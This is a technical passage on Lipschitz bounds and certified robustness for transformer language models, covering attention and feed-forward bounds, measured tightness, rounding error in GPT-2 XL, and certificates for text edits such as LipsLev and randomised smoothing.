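Twelve sublayers of bound 3.12 now give about 7.0, and no number of them gives more than 8.3. A margin of 5 would certify a radius of 0.5. Giving each sublayer a twelfth of the weight changes what the model computes, so this is not a tighter bound on the earlier model. GPT-2's scaling by $1/\sqrt N$ is too weak to stop the bound from growing with depth, since $(1+L_F/\sqrt N)^N$ increases roughly like $e^{L_F\sqrt N}$.

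Newhouse and colleagues take $\alpha=1/N$ from Large and colleagues. They point out that this choice makes the bound independent of depth only if the activations also stay small, because the bound for attention depends on the size of the activations.

*LipsFormer* uses $x+\alpha F(x)$ with a learned $\alpha$. Each connection has the bound $1+\alpha L_F$, which always exceeds 1 and is unknown until training ends. When Newhouse and colleagues reproduced this design in a language model, they initialized $\alpha$ to one over the number of residual connections, about 0.04. After training, its largest entries were typically around 0.5 for attention and 0.15 for the feed-forward sublayers.

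### Why dot-product attention has no global bound

An attention sublayer runs several heads in parallel. For token $i$, a head outputs

$$o_i=V\sum_jP_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_i^\top Ax_j}}{\sum_m e^{x_i^\top Ax_m}}.$$

The matrix $A$ combines the head's query and key matrices and includes the division by the square root of the head's width. The weights $P_{ij}$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the token vectors, and $V$ maps this average to the output.

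Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this function has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs. Take three tokens with one entry each, 0, $R$ and $-R$, and set $A=V=1$. The first token's scores are all zero, so it averages the three tokens equally and its output is 0. Moving it to a small positive number shifts weight towards $R$ and away from $-R$. The derivative of its output is

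$$\frac13+\frac{2R^2}{3},$$

where the second term is the variance of the tokens. For $R=10$ the derivative is 67, and moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output by 0.67. For $R=100$ it is about 6,667. The square arises because widely spread tokens both shift the weights faster and make each shift of weight count for more.

The proof covers every $p$-norm, and Kim and colleagues show that adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't help. They propose L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between one token's query and the other's key. If queries and keys share one matrix, L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs, which grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. For twelve heads with GPT-2's widths and basic initialization, their formula gives a bound of about 150 for a text of 1,024 tokens. Standard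 language models don't use L2 attention, so their bounds need a limit on the input.

### Attention on inputs of limited length

Normalisation supplies that limit, because it keeps every token that enters the attention sublayer below some length $R$. Suppose the tokens change by small vectors $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$, with total Euclidean length $\|\Delta\|$. The output for one token then changes for three reasons:

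1. The averaged vectors move. Their weights add up to 1, so the average moves by at most $\|\Delta\|$.
2. The token's own query changes, which shifts its weights. This moves the average by at most $R^2\|A\|\|\Delta\|$, because the variance of the tokens in any direction is at most $R^2$.
3. The keys of the tokens change, which shifts the weights again and moves the average by at most the same amount.

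One output therefore moves by at most $\|V\|(1+2\|A\|R^2)\|\Delta\|$, and combining $n$ outputs gives

$$\sqrt n\,\|V\|\,(1+2\|A\|R^2).$$

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, state this bound as an improvement on an earlier one by Castin and colleagues, which has the same dependence on $n$ but a larger constant. For masked attention, where each token sees only itself and earlier tokens, Castin and colleagues prove

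$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n}.$$

At GPT-2's widths and basic initialization, with token vectors of length $\sqrt{768}$, $\|V\|$ is about 0.71 and $\|A\|R^2$ is at most 49. For 1,024 tokens, the masked bound is about 1,900 per head. Combining the twelve heads through their shared output matrix gives a bound of about 7,400, compared with 3.1 for the feed-forward sublayer.

The Lipschitz constant of attention can actually grow like $\sqrt n$, because when every token gives almost all its weight to the same token, moving that token moves all $n$ outputs together. Castin and colleagues prove that, when $V$ is the identity, the constant can reach at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ for texts up to a length that grows exponentially with the size of the scores. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, that length is far longer than any real text. The paper also gives a bound that doesn't depend on $n$, but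 it is exponential in $\|A\|R^2$ and exceeds $10^{44}$ in the GPT-2 example.

On ordinary text, the local constants they measured in BERT and in an untrained GPT-2 grew more slowly, roughly like $n^{1/4}$. On inputs they constructed to be sensitive, the constants grew at the rate $\sqrt n$. In pretrained GPT-2, growth could be faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer texts had token vectors with larger norms after normalisation.

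A certificate for a single next-token prediction can avoid the factor $\sqrt n$. The three estimates above also hold if $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest change to any one token. If the change in the $n$ outputs is measured the same way, combining them adds no factor of $\sqrt n$. The bound for a head is then $\|V\|(1+2\|A\|R^2)$, about 71 in the example for a text of any length, and the bound for the whole attention sublayer is about 270. The certificate also covers Euclidean perturbations of the same radius, since no single token can move further than the sequence as a whole.

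Even so, attention contributes most of the total bound. Twelve attention sublayers with residual connections multiply the bound by about $10^{29}$ in the largest-change distance and about $10^{46}$ in the Euclidean distance, while the twelve feed-forward sublayers multiply it by $2.4\times10^7$.

### A bound that depends on the attention map

Yudin and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the weights the model actually assigns. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and $P$ the matrix of attention weights. At that input, the Jacobian of one head has norm at most

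$$\|V\|\left(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\|M_i\|\right),$$

where $M_i$ is the Jacobian of the softmax for token $i$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the largest and second-largest weights in row $i$, then

$$\|M_i\|\le p_1(1-p_1+p_2).$$

The spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian is at most ½, which it reaches when two tokens share all the weight equally. It is about 0.02 when one token has 99% of the weight and another has 1%, and 0.001 when 1,000 tokens have equal weights. Attention weights are therefore least sensitive to changes in the scores when they are either sharply focused or spread evenly over many tokens.

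The formula uses the worst row, so one token that splits its attention evenly can determine the result. This is a particular problem in masked models, where the second token can see only two tokens and may well split its attention evenly between them.

The bound also grows with $\|X\|^2$, which is larger when the tokens point in similar directions. With 1,024 tokens in random directions at GPT-2's sizes, $\|X\|^2$ is about 3,600, and the bound for one head is at most 185, even with the softmax term at its maximum. If all the tokens were nearly identical, $\|X\|^2$ would be close to 790,000. In the worst case, the bound therefore grows in proportion to $n$, faster than Castin and colleagues' bound. On a large vision transformer with 196 tokens per image, Yudin and colleagues found their bound tighter than all the earlier ones they compared it with, but they did not test it on language models.

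The formula bounds the Jacobian at one input, but a certificate has to cover a whole region, so it also needs a bound on how much the attention weights can change within that region.

Yudin and colleagues used the softmax term as a training penalty for an image classifier. One version lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8% and raised accuracy under an attack of size 4/255 from 13.1% to 18.9%. The improvement was measured by attacking the model and was not certified. Another version, which also compares the largest weights with smaller ones, doesn't work directly with masked attention because the first few tokens have too few weights to compare.

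### Activation sizes in later attention sublayers

Without normalisation, the limit $R$ has to come from the earlier sublayers. Newhouse and colleagues removed normalisation from their models and computed the limit layer by layer. They cap the RMS size of every embedding at 1. A feed-forward sublayer can multiply the size by at most the product of its two matrix norms, and an attention sublayer by at most the product of its value and output norms. The resulting limits on the queries, keys and values enter the attention bound

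$$\max\big(1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big),$$

where each norm is the largest RMS size of any token's value, query or key vector. The formula applies to attention that divides its scores by the head width $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

A loose feed-forward bound therefore inflates the model's Lipschitz bound both directly, as a factor, and indirectly, by raising the size limit, which enters every later attention bound as a square. Suppose each feed-forward sublayer has a norm product of 3, the model uses plain residual connections, and all attention matrices have norm 1. Each feed-forward sublayer then multiplies the size limit by 4 and every later attention bound by 16. Over twelve layers, the feed-forward sublayers directly contribute a factor of $4^{12}$, about 17 million. Through the attention bounds, they contribute another factor of $16^{1+2+\cdots+11}=16^{66}$, about $3\times10^{79}$,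 even if attention never increases the sizes.

Weighted residual connections prevent this when the norms are moderate. With $\alpha=1/24$ in the same example, each feed-forward sublayer raises the size limit by only 8%, and the indirect contribution over twelve layers is a factor of about 2.3. But if both matrices have norm 8, the size limit grows 3.6-fold per sublayer and passes one million before the last attention sublayer. Newhouse and colleagues had to allow norms of roughly this size to get good accuracy, so their bounds still grow rapidly with depth.

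Their formula for other score scales contains an error that makes the bound too small. For scores $s\,q^\top k$, the formula multiplies the term $\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)$ by $\sqrt{sd}$, but the factor should be $sd$, because the scale affects both the size of the queries and keys and the size of their changes. With the standard scale and a head width of 64, the correct factor is 8 and the printed one is about 2.8.

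In models with normalisation, the size limit for attention no longer depends on earlier sublayers, but a loose feed-forward bound can still weaken the certificate in a second way. If a token's vector has length 28 when it reaches a normalisation step, and the bounds so far only prove that it moves by at most 30, they do not rule out that it shrinks to zero. The certificate then has to use the global normalisation factor instead of the much smaller local one.

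### The embedding and output matrices

The embedding matrix adds no factor to the bound if the perturbation applies to the embedding vectors. It matters when one token replaces another, because the size of the perturbation is the distance between their embeddings. At GPT-2's initialization, two random embeddings are about 0.78 apart. When two texts have tokens in the same positions, the position vectors cancel and don't affect the bound.

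The output matrix adds a factor, but its spectral norm overstates the effect. With 50,257 rows, 768 columns and the same initialization, its norm is about 5.0, which would reduce the certified radius for the twelve feed-forward sublayers from $1.5\times10^{-7}$ to $2.9\times10^{-8}$. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved a tighter bound for networks ending in a matrix. It replaces $\sqrt2$ times the spectral norm, about 7.1 here, with the distance between the two classes' rows, typically about 0.78. This gives a radius of about $2.7\times10^{-7}$.

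Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the bound and the margin by the same factor, so it leaves the certified radius unchanged. For example, dividing the scores by the bound $L$ gives any classifier a Lipschitz bound of 1 without making it more robust. A whole-model bound is therefore informative only alongside the model's margins.

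## Measured tightness on trained models

Nobody knows the true Lipschitz constant of a large trained network, so researchers can't measure exactly how loose an upper bound computed from its weights is. Instead, they compare it with the largest Jacobian norm they can find at any input, which is a lower bound on the constant. The true constant lies between the two bounds, so their ratio limits how loose the upper bound can be. If the upper bound is 1,000 and the largest Jacobian norm found is 50, the upper bound is at most 20 times the true constant. It could also be exact, if the search missed the inputs with the largest Jacobian norms.

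For the untrained GPT-2 sublayer at its basic initialization, the two-matrix bound is 3.1 and the Jacobian at zero input has norm 0.68, so the ratio is about 4.6. The averaged-operator bound of 2.4 lowers the ratio to 3.5 without any change to the model. LipSDP or a better search for steep inputs might lower it further.

### Finding steep inputs

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compute the Jacobian norm at every training input, or at a large sample of them, and take the maximum. Their upper bound is the ordinary product bound.

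Dividing the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs also gives a lower bound, but this works less well than computing Jacobian norms. A pair of inputs gives only the average stretch along the line between them, while the Jacobian norm at a point gives the greatest stretch in any direction. In one network, the best pair of training inputs gave a lower bound of 8.8, and the best single Jacobian gave 19.4. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of inputs.

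Another option is to search beyond the data. Luo and colleagues describe using an optimiser such as Adam to move an input towards steeper regions. The search can stop at a local peak, so its result is still only a lower bound. When Khromov and Singh computed Jacobians at adversarially altered training images, the lower bound rose only slightly.

Stopping power iteration early is safe here, because an underestimate of a Jacobian norm is still a valid lower bound.

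The amount of computation needed to find the Jacobian's norm depends on the Jacobian's size. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input values, Khromov and Singh estimate that finding the norm for all 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they used random subsets.

### Two-matrix networks during training

Khromov and Singh did not test language models and named language as a subject for future work. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues studied the feed-forward sublayers of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025), but did not measure Jacobian norms. Neither work gives a ratio of upper to lower bound for a sublayer of a trained language model.

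The measurement would take little compute. In the smallest GPT-2, the Jacobian of a sublayer at one token is only a 768 × 768 matrix. Power iteration can find its norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the two weight matrices, their transposes, and the activation slopes at that token.

The closest substitute for a transformer feed-forward layer is a small classifier with the same two-matrix shape. Khromov and Singh trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a ten-class dataset of 4,000 training examples with 40 numbers each. At a hidden width of 256, training multiplied the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by 63 and the upper bound by 66. At a width of 65,536, it multiplied the lower bound by 40 and the upper bound by 10, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound fell to a quarter of its initial value.

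The ratios can be estimated from these factors. If the weights started at the default initialization of PyTorch, the library used in the experiments, random matrix theory gives a starting product bound of about 1.4 for the narrower network. The measured lower bound in one run was 0.369, which makes the ratio about 3.8 before training and about 4 afterwards. The same calculation for the wider network gives a ratio of roughly 40 before training and 10 afterwards.

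The wide network's bound starts out so loose because the up-projection maps the input into a 40-dimensional part of the hidden space, while the down-projection depends only on a 10-dimensional part. In a space of 65,536 dimensions, two such parts chosen at random barely overlap. Training aligns them more closely, so the true sensitivity can rise faster than the product of the norms. This effect is much more limited in language models, because their hidden layers are usually only about four times as wide as the input.

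The trend can reverse late in training. From epoch 2,500 to epoch 83,000, the upper bound of the 256-unit network grew roughly as the 0.59th power of the number of epochs and the lower bound as the 0.46th power, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower increased by a factor of about 1.6. Since the ratio ended close to its value at the start of training, it must have shrunk before epoch 2,500.

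Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, partly explains the steady growth of both bounds. Once a network classifies its training data correctly, scaling up its scores keeps lowering the loss. This raises the bounds but leaves the certified radii unchanged. However, Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, which doesn't reward ever larger scores.

### Whole networks

When inputs are two-dimensional, researchers can check almost the entire input space. Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 45 points in a plane, divided into three classes. The product bound was 389.1, and the largest Jacobian norm at any training point was 135.8. They then computed the norm at a million points on a grid, where the largest value was 144.2. The training maximum was therefore within 6% of the grid maximum, while the product bound was 2.7 times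 the grid maximum.

The steepest points lay near the boundaries between classes, where the network's output has to change over a short distance. Training points from different classes were close together, so some lay near those boundaries. That explains why 45 points did almost as well as a million.

Even the grid gives no upper bound, since a ReLU network can have a steep piece that fits between two grid points.

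The gap is far larger for deep networks. Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier with residual connections, on ImageNet and measured its Jacobians on 200,000 images. The product bound was already about $10^{27}$ before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 6.3 per layer if spread evenly over 50 layers.

| Network | Data for the lower bound | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
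|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one hidden layer of 256 | 4,000 MNIST1D examples | about 4 (estimated) |
| ReLU, one hidden layer of 65,536 | 4,000 MNIST1D examples | about 10 (estimated) |
| ReLU, two hidden layers of 100 | 45 points in a plane | 2.9 |
| ResNet50 | 200,000 ImageNet images | about $10^{40}$ |
| Vision transformer | 50,000 ImageNet images | no finite upper bound |

All the norms in the table are Euclidean. The vision transformer has no ratio because it uses dot-product attention. Even a transformer language model that Newhouse and colleagues trained with limits on its weight norms had a whole-model bound of $10^{264}$.

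Depth also affects the lower bound. In small ReLU networks with up to five hidden layers, the ratio grew roughly as depth to the power 2.8 before training and 1.3 after. As in the very wide network, training brought the actual sensitivity closer to the product.

Widening a network does not always increase its Lipschitz constant. When Khromov and Singh widened a convolutional classifier for small photographs, both bounds rose until the network had about as many parameters as there were training images, then fell. Test loss followed the same pattern. A network that can only just fit its training data needs an output that changes sharply with its input, while a larger network can fit the same data more smoothly.

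They conclude that the lower bound follows the network's sensitivity around its data much better than the upper bound does. To test this on ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms at these blended images were higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that most of the $10^{40}$ gap comes from the product bound. It is weaker evidence about the worst input near any particular image, because they did not choose the blends to maximize the Jacobian norm.

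### Relative sensitivity

Budzinskiy and colleagues approach sensitivity from numerical analysis, where the usual measure is the condition number:

$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\|J(x)\|\,\|x\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

If the condition number is 5, a 1% change in the input can change the output by up to about 5%. The Lipschitz constant limits the absolute change instead. Multiplying the down-projection by 10 multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 10 but leaves the condition number unchanged, because the output also grows by a factor of 10.

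A condition number also shows when large terms cancel. Suppose a sublayer has two hidden units that copy positive inputs, and it outputs their difference. For the input $(100, 99)$, the output is 1. The Lipschitz constant is only 1.41, but the condition number is about 199, and raising the first entry by 1% doubles the output.

For an ungated sublayer with GELU or a similar activation, Budzinskiy and colleagues divide the hidden units into three groups according to their values before the activation:

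1. Units with strongly negative values have a slope close to 0, at most some small number $\eta$ in size.
2. Units with values near zero can have any slope up to the maximum $s$.
3. Units with strongly positive values have a slope close to 1, at most $1+\eta$.

For each group they keep only its rows of the up-projection and its columns of the down-projection, and multiply the norms of these two smaller matrices. With $\nu_-$, $\nu_0$ and $\nu_+$ for the three products, the condition number satisfies

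$$\kappa(x)\le\big(\eta\,\nu_-+s\,\nu_0+(1+\eta)\,\nu_+\big)\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

In a ReLU layer with no pre-activation exactly at zero, only the active units contribute to the Jacobian. At GPT-2's basic initialization, the product of the two full weight matrices' norms is 2.76. The product is about 1.8 if only a random half of the hidden units are active, and about 0.8 if only a tenth are. This is one reason the Jacobian's norm at an ordinary input can be much smaller than the two-matrix bound.

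With GELU, the split can also make the estimate worse because it adds the norms of separate groups. For example, two random halves with a product of 1.8 each give an estimate of 3.6. Putting every unit in the middle group recovers the two-matrix bound, so one can always use the smaller result.

The version for gated sublayers such as SwiGLU groups the units by their gate values. Its main term contains the norm of the gate projection with each row multiplied by the corresponding entry of $W_vx$ at the given input. This term uses the actual hidden values, whereas Pethick's bound has to allow for the largest possible ones.

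The growth of gated sublayers looks much less alarming when measured by condition number. With a ReLU gate and no biases, doubling the input quadruples the output, so $J(x)x=2f(x)$ and the condition number is at least 2 at every input with a nonzero output. For the one-unit function $x\,\text{SiLU}(x)$, it is almost exactly 2 at large positive $x$, so raising $x$ from 100 to 101, a 1% increase, raises the output by only about 2%.

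A certificate still needs the absolute change in the scores, because it compares that change with a margin. A condition number also describes only infinitesimal changes at one input. A finite change adds an error term that grows with the square of the change's size, and a certificate would need a proven bound on that term.

### Large activations in a few coordinates

In many pre-trained language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest, often the same ones for many tokens. These coordinates strongly affect sensitivity measurements because of the normalisation before each sublayer.

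RMSNorm with gain 1 has a sensitivity of about 1 at a token vector whose entries are all about 1 in size. If the vector has width 1,600, as in GPT-2 XL, and one entry grows to 400, the root mean square rises to about 10 and the sensitivity falls to 0.1. The Jacobian norm measured at this token is correspondingly small, but the global bound on the normalisation doesn't change. The upper bound can therefore look ten times looser on a sample containing only such tokens than on one that also includes tokens without the large entry.

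The condition number also depends on the choice of norm. In the Euclidean norm, RMSNorm with equal gains has a condition number of exactly 1 for every nonzero input. In the maximum norm, Budzinskiy and colleagues show that it can reach about $(\sqrt d+1)/2$, which is 20.5 at a width of 1,600. This happens when one entry is 1 and all the others are close to 1/40. Raising each small entry by 0.001, which is 0.1% of the largest entry, increases the sum of squares by 4% and so lowers the largest output entry by about 2%.

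LayerNorm removes most of this effect when the small entries are all equal, because it subtracts their common value. Its condition number is then about 2. If the small entries alternate in sign, their mean is close to zero and LayerNorm is as sensitive as RMSNorm.

Large coordinates can also justify smaller estimates of rounding error. Budzinskiy and colleagues note that if one coordinate dominates the input, the size of the hidden vector depends mainly on one column of the up-projection. The relevant norm is then close to a single weight instead of a row sum. If the weights are similar in size, this makes the estimate about 1,600 times smaller in GPT-2 XL.

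A robustness certificate can't use that reduction. Rounding errors tend to be proportional to the numbers being rounded, so they are largest in the large coordinate, but an adversary can change every coordinate by the same amount and choose the signs that do the most damage. The certificate must use the full row sums to cover that case.

### Rounding errors in GPT-2 XL

Rounding is a natural test of how a real model responds to tiny perturbations, because each operation adds a small error that later layers enlarge or shrink. For a single sublayer, Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that the error is at most a small multiple of the product of the precision and the size the output would have if no terms cancelled.

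Rounding to the 16-bit format BF16 changes a number by at most about 0.4%. Rounding the inputs of each matrix multiplication then contributes an error of at most 1.8% of that size for a GELU sublayer and 2.5% for SwiGLU. For SwiGLU, that size grows with the square of the input.

Over a whole model, the growth of the residual stream turns out to be as important as the weights. A longer stream vector makes the next normalisation step less sensitive, so each sublayer enlarges earlier errors by less. Budzinskiy and colleagues assume that the stream is at least $c\,m^{\upsilon}$ long after $m$ sublayers, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\upsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\chi$ combines the effects of the weights, the normalisation and $c$, the amplification from sublayer 1 to sublayer $N$ is at most

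$$\prod_{m=2}^{N}\left(1+\frac{\chi}{m^{\upsilon}}\right).$$

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and so 96 sublayers. The simplified estimates that they derive from this product give the following limits for $\chi=1$:

| Growth of the residual stream | Limit on the amplification |
|---|---|
| None ($\upsilon=0$) | about $2\times10^{41}$ |
| Square root of depth ($\upsilon=0.5$) | about $4\times10^{7}$ |
| Proportional to depth ($\upsilon=1$) | 96 |

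Square-root growth is typical early in training. The difference between the rows explains how a deep transformer can stay stable even though the product of its global bounds is enormous. But the improvement depends on a lower limit on the stream's length, and a certificate would require proof that this limit holds for every perturbed input, not just observations on ordinary text.

In practice, $\chi$ is also much larger than 1. Budzinskiy and colleagues computed the maximum-norm product of the two feed-forward matrices in each layer of GPT-2 XL, with pre-trained and with random weights. The pre-trained products were 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude larger, and the paper describes the resulting worst-case error bound as practically vacuous.

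They ran both versions of the model on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and measured the error by comparing results in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. In the random model, the error grew more slowly than exponentially with depth, and more slowly than the theoretical bound. In the pre-trained model, it grew exponentially but slowly. The theory had suggested polynomial growth, and they attribute the difference to the size of the weights, which varies from layer to layer in the pre-trained model.

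Multiplying all the matrices that write to the residual stream by a constant increased the random model's absolute error in proportion to the constant but hardly changed its relative error. The pre-trained model behaved differently between factors of 2 and 5, where the growth pattern of its residual stream changed, but its error was proportional again beyond 5. A Lipschitz bound on the sublayers alone increases in proportion to the constant, so it would not show either the stable relative error or the change in behaviour.

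### Why stability on data is not a certificate

Rounding errors are unlikely to point in the worst direction. For example, a matrix of width 768 might have one singular value of 10 and all the others equal to 1. A random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.036 along the most-stretched direction, so the matrix typically lengthens it by a factor of 1.06. The product bound for twelve such matrices is $10^{12}$, but if their most-stretched directions are unrelated, a random perturbation typically grows only about twofold. An adversary who can compute gradients can search for a much worse direction.

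Measuring the full Jacobian norm solves this problem at the inputs tested, but it leaves out the inputs in between. A sublayer with two ReLU units can compute

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(1000x-500)-\text{ReLU}(1000x-501).$$

The output is 0 up to $x=0.5$, rises to 1 by $x=0.501$ and stays there. The true Lipschitz constant is 1,000 and the two-matrix bound is 2,000. If the slope is measured at 100 random points between 0 and 1, there is a 90% chance that every measurement is zero. Dividing a margin by this zero estimate would give an unlimited radius, even for the input 0.499, where a change of 0.002 moves the output from 0 to 1.

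## Turning a sensitivity bound into a guarantee about text

A certified radius is a distance between vectors, but people change a text by replacing, inserting or deleting characters and words. Each edit moves the embeddings by a fixed amount that may be large. To turn a Lipschitz bound into a guarantee about text, a certifier must work out how far the permitted edits can move the embeddings.

### Replacing tokens

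Suppose someone replaces $k$ tokens, and each replacement moves the embedding at its position by at most $\delta$. The other positions stay where they are, so the squared distance between the two sequences is at most $k\delta^2$, and the distance is at most $\sqrt k\,\delta$. By the margin certificate, the prediction cannot change if

$$m(x)>\sqrt2\,L\,\sqrt k\,\delta.$$

With a margin of 4 and $\delta=1$, the Lipschitz bound $L$ must be below $4/\sqrt2$, or 2.83, to cover one replacement. It must be below 1.41 for four replacements and below 0.28 for a hundred.

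Transformer bounds are far above these limits. With a margin of 5 and the typical distance of 0.78 between GPT-2's initial embeddings, certifying a single token replacement requires a bound below about 4.5. The stack of twelve feed-forward sublayers had a bound of about 370, even with GPT-2's extra scaling and without any attention.

The factor $\sqrt k$ disappears if $L$ is defined with respect to the largest change in any one token. The condition is then $m(x)>\sqrt2\,L\,\delta$, however many tokens are replaced. But if $\delta$ is large enough to cover any pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the certificate proves that the model makes the same prediction for every text of that length. No useful model does that, so this version only makes sense when $\delta$ is small.

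### What an embedding ball covers

The certificate covers every sequence of vectors in a ball of the certified radius. Few of those sequences, if any, correspond to real text. If the nearest other token embedding is further away than the radius, the certificate is valid but doesn't cover any edits to the text.

A certifier can handle synonym substitutions by fixing a list of permitted replacements for each word and measuring how far the furthest one moves the embedding. Using a separate distance for each position gives a tighter bound than using the largest distance throughout. For example, if the furthest synonyms of three words are 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 away, replacing any two of the words moves the embedded sequence by at most $\sqrt{0.4^2+1.2^2}$, or about 1.26. Using 1.2 for every word would give a bound of about 1.70.

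Distance in embedding space is only a rough guide to meaning. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar embeddings. A ball wide enough to include a word's synonyms may also include its opposite, and a sentiment classifier shouldn't give the same answer for both.

Insertions and deletions don't fit, because they change the number of tokens and shift everything after them. Inserting a one-token word at the start of a 100-token text moves every token one place later. Compared position by position, this looks like a hundred replacements, with a distance of about 7.8 at GPT-2's initialization instead of the 0.78 for a single replacement. Typos and synonyms can cause the same problem, since a misspelled word or a synonym may take several tokens where the original word took one.

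### LipsLev: a Lipschitz constant for edit distance

One solution is to measure changes to the input directly in edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, which bounds how much a classifier's margin can change per edit. LipsLev works for convolutional networks that read text one character at a time, but not for transformers.

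Inside the network, the characters become vectors, so the Levenshtein distance no longer applies. LipsLev replaces it with the ERP distance, which aligns two sequences by inserting zero vectors and adds up the lengths of the differences between aligned vectors, using the alignment that makes this sum smallest. An extra vector in one sequence therefore adds at most its own length to the distance, however many vectors come after it.

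The bound has one factor for each stage of the network:

1. One edit moves the embedding sequence by at most $M(E)$. This is the length of the longest character embedding or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer slides a window of $q$ characters along the text and multiplies each position in the window by its own matrix. A changed vector passes through all $q$ matrices as the window moves, so the layer's factor $M(K)$ is the sum of their norms. ReLU adds nothing.
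3. The network adds up the vectors from all positions. The sum moves by no more than the ERP distance.
4. The final matrix converts the sum into scores. The lead of class $c$ over class $j$ changes by at most the distance between their rows, $\|w_c-w_j\|$, times the movement of the sum.

For one convolutional layer, each edit changes the lead by at most

$$G=\|w_c-w_j\|\,M(K)\,M(E).$$

If the lead is 4 and $G$ is 1.5, the prediction stays the same after any two edits, since $4/1.5$ is about 2.67. The bound grows with the number of edits rather than its square root because the ERP distance adds lengths, not their squares.

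Ordinary training makes $G$ far too large. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, a normally trained network was 87.2% accurate but had a $G$ of about 129, and LipsLev could not certify any of its predictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's factor during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. This reduced accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

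They tested networks with a single convolutional layer on four datasets. For one edit, they also found the exact robust accuracy by running the network on every text one edit away. This was too slow for two edits, so the table instead gives the accuracy under a strong attack, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Each row uses the norm that gave the highest verified accuracy at one edit.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Exact, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
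|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (film sentiment) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |

On AG-News, LipsLev verifies about five-eighths of the predictions that are correct and stable under one edit. Its best results are on Fake-News, but they cover only 50 articles. On 1,000 articles, it verified 88.93% at one edit, 24.13% at five and 4.27% at ten.

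Longer texts were easier to verify. On AG-News, verified texts averaged 259 characters and unverified ones 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture probably contributes too. The network sums over positions, so a longer text can build up a larger margin, while the limit on the effect of one edit stays the same.

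LipsLev is fast because it needs only one forward pass to compute a certificate. On the AG-News model it took 0.0097 seconds per text, while brute force took 29 seconds because a text could have up to 85,686 neighbours one edit away. An interval method, which tracks upper and lower limits for each number in the network, took 32 seconds and verified only 29.10%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues claim a speed-up of four to seven orders of magnitude, but the runtimes they list give ratios from about 900 to 165,000, or three to five orders, and about 3,000 for this AG-News model.

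LipsLev is difficult to extend to language models. Attention needs a local Lipschitz bound, and the known ones don't apply to edit distance. A tokeniser would also need its own bound on how many tokens a one-character edit can change. Removing the tokeniser would avoid the need for that bound, but transformers tend to do poorly on classification from single characters. Even in convolutional networks, both accuracy and verified accuracy fell as the number of layers rose from one to four.

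### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which needs no layer bounds, makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and returns the class the model predicts most often. Images are usually altered by adding Gaussian noise. Tokens are discrete and can't be altered by adding a little noise, so *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random parts of the text. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends that method to more than two classes.

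Suppose that each word has a 90% chance of deletion and an attacker replaces one word. In 90% of the random copies that word is gone, and the copy is the same as it would have been for the original text. The vote share of any class can therefore change by at most 10 percentage points. With $k$ replacements, all the replaced words are gone in a fraction $0.9^k$ of the copies, so a class with vote share $p$ keeps at least

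$$p-(1-0.9^k).$$

In a two-class problem, a class with 95% of the votes keeps at least 54% after five replacements and still wins. After six, the guaranteed share drops to 48%, so the class could lose. The same argument works for insertions and deletions, because random deletion can reduce the old and new versions to the same shorter text.

This guarantee holds for any model, including transformers with ordinary attention, because the proof does not depend on the model's internal structure. It also covers typos that change the tokenisation. If the certifier deletes whole words before the tokeniser runs, a misspelled word counts as one replacement however many tokens it becomes.

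The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, though, not to the original model's single answer. It is also probabilistic because the certifier has to estimate the true vote shares from a sample.

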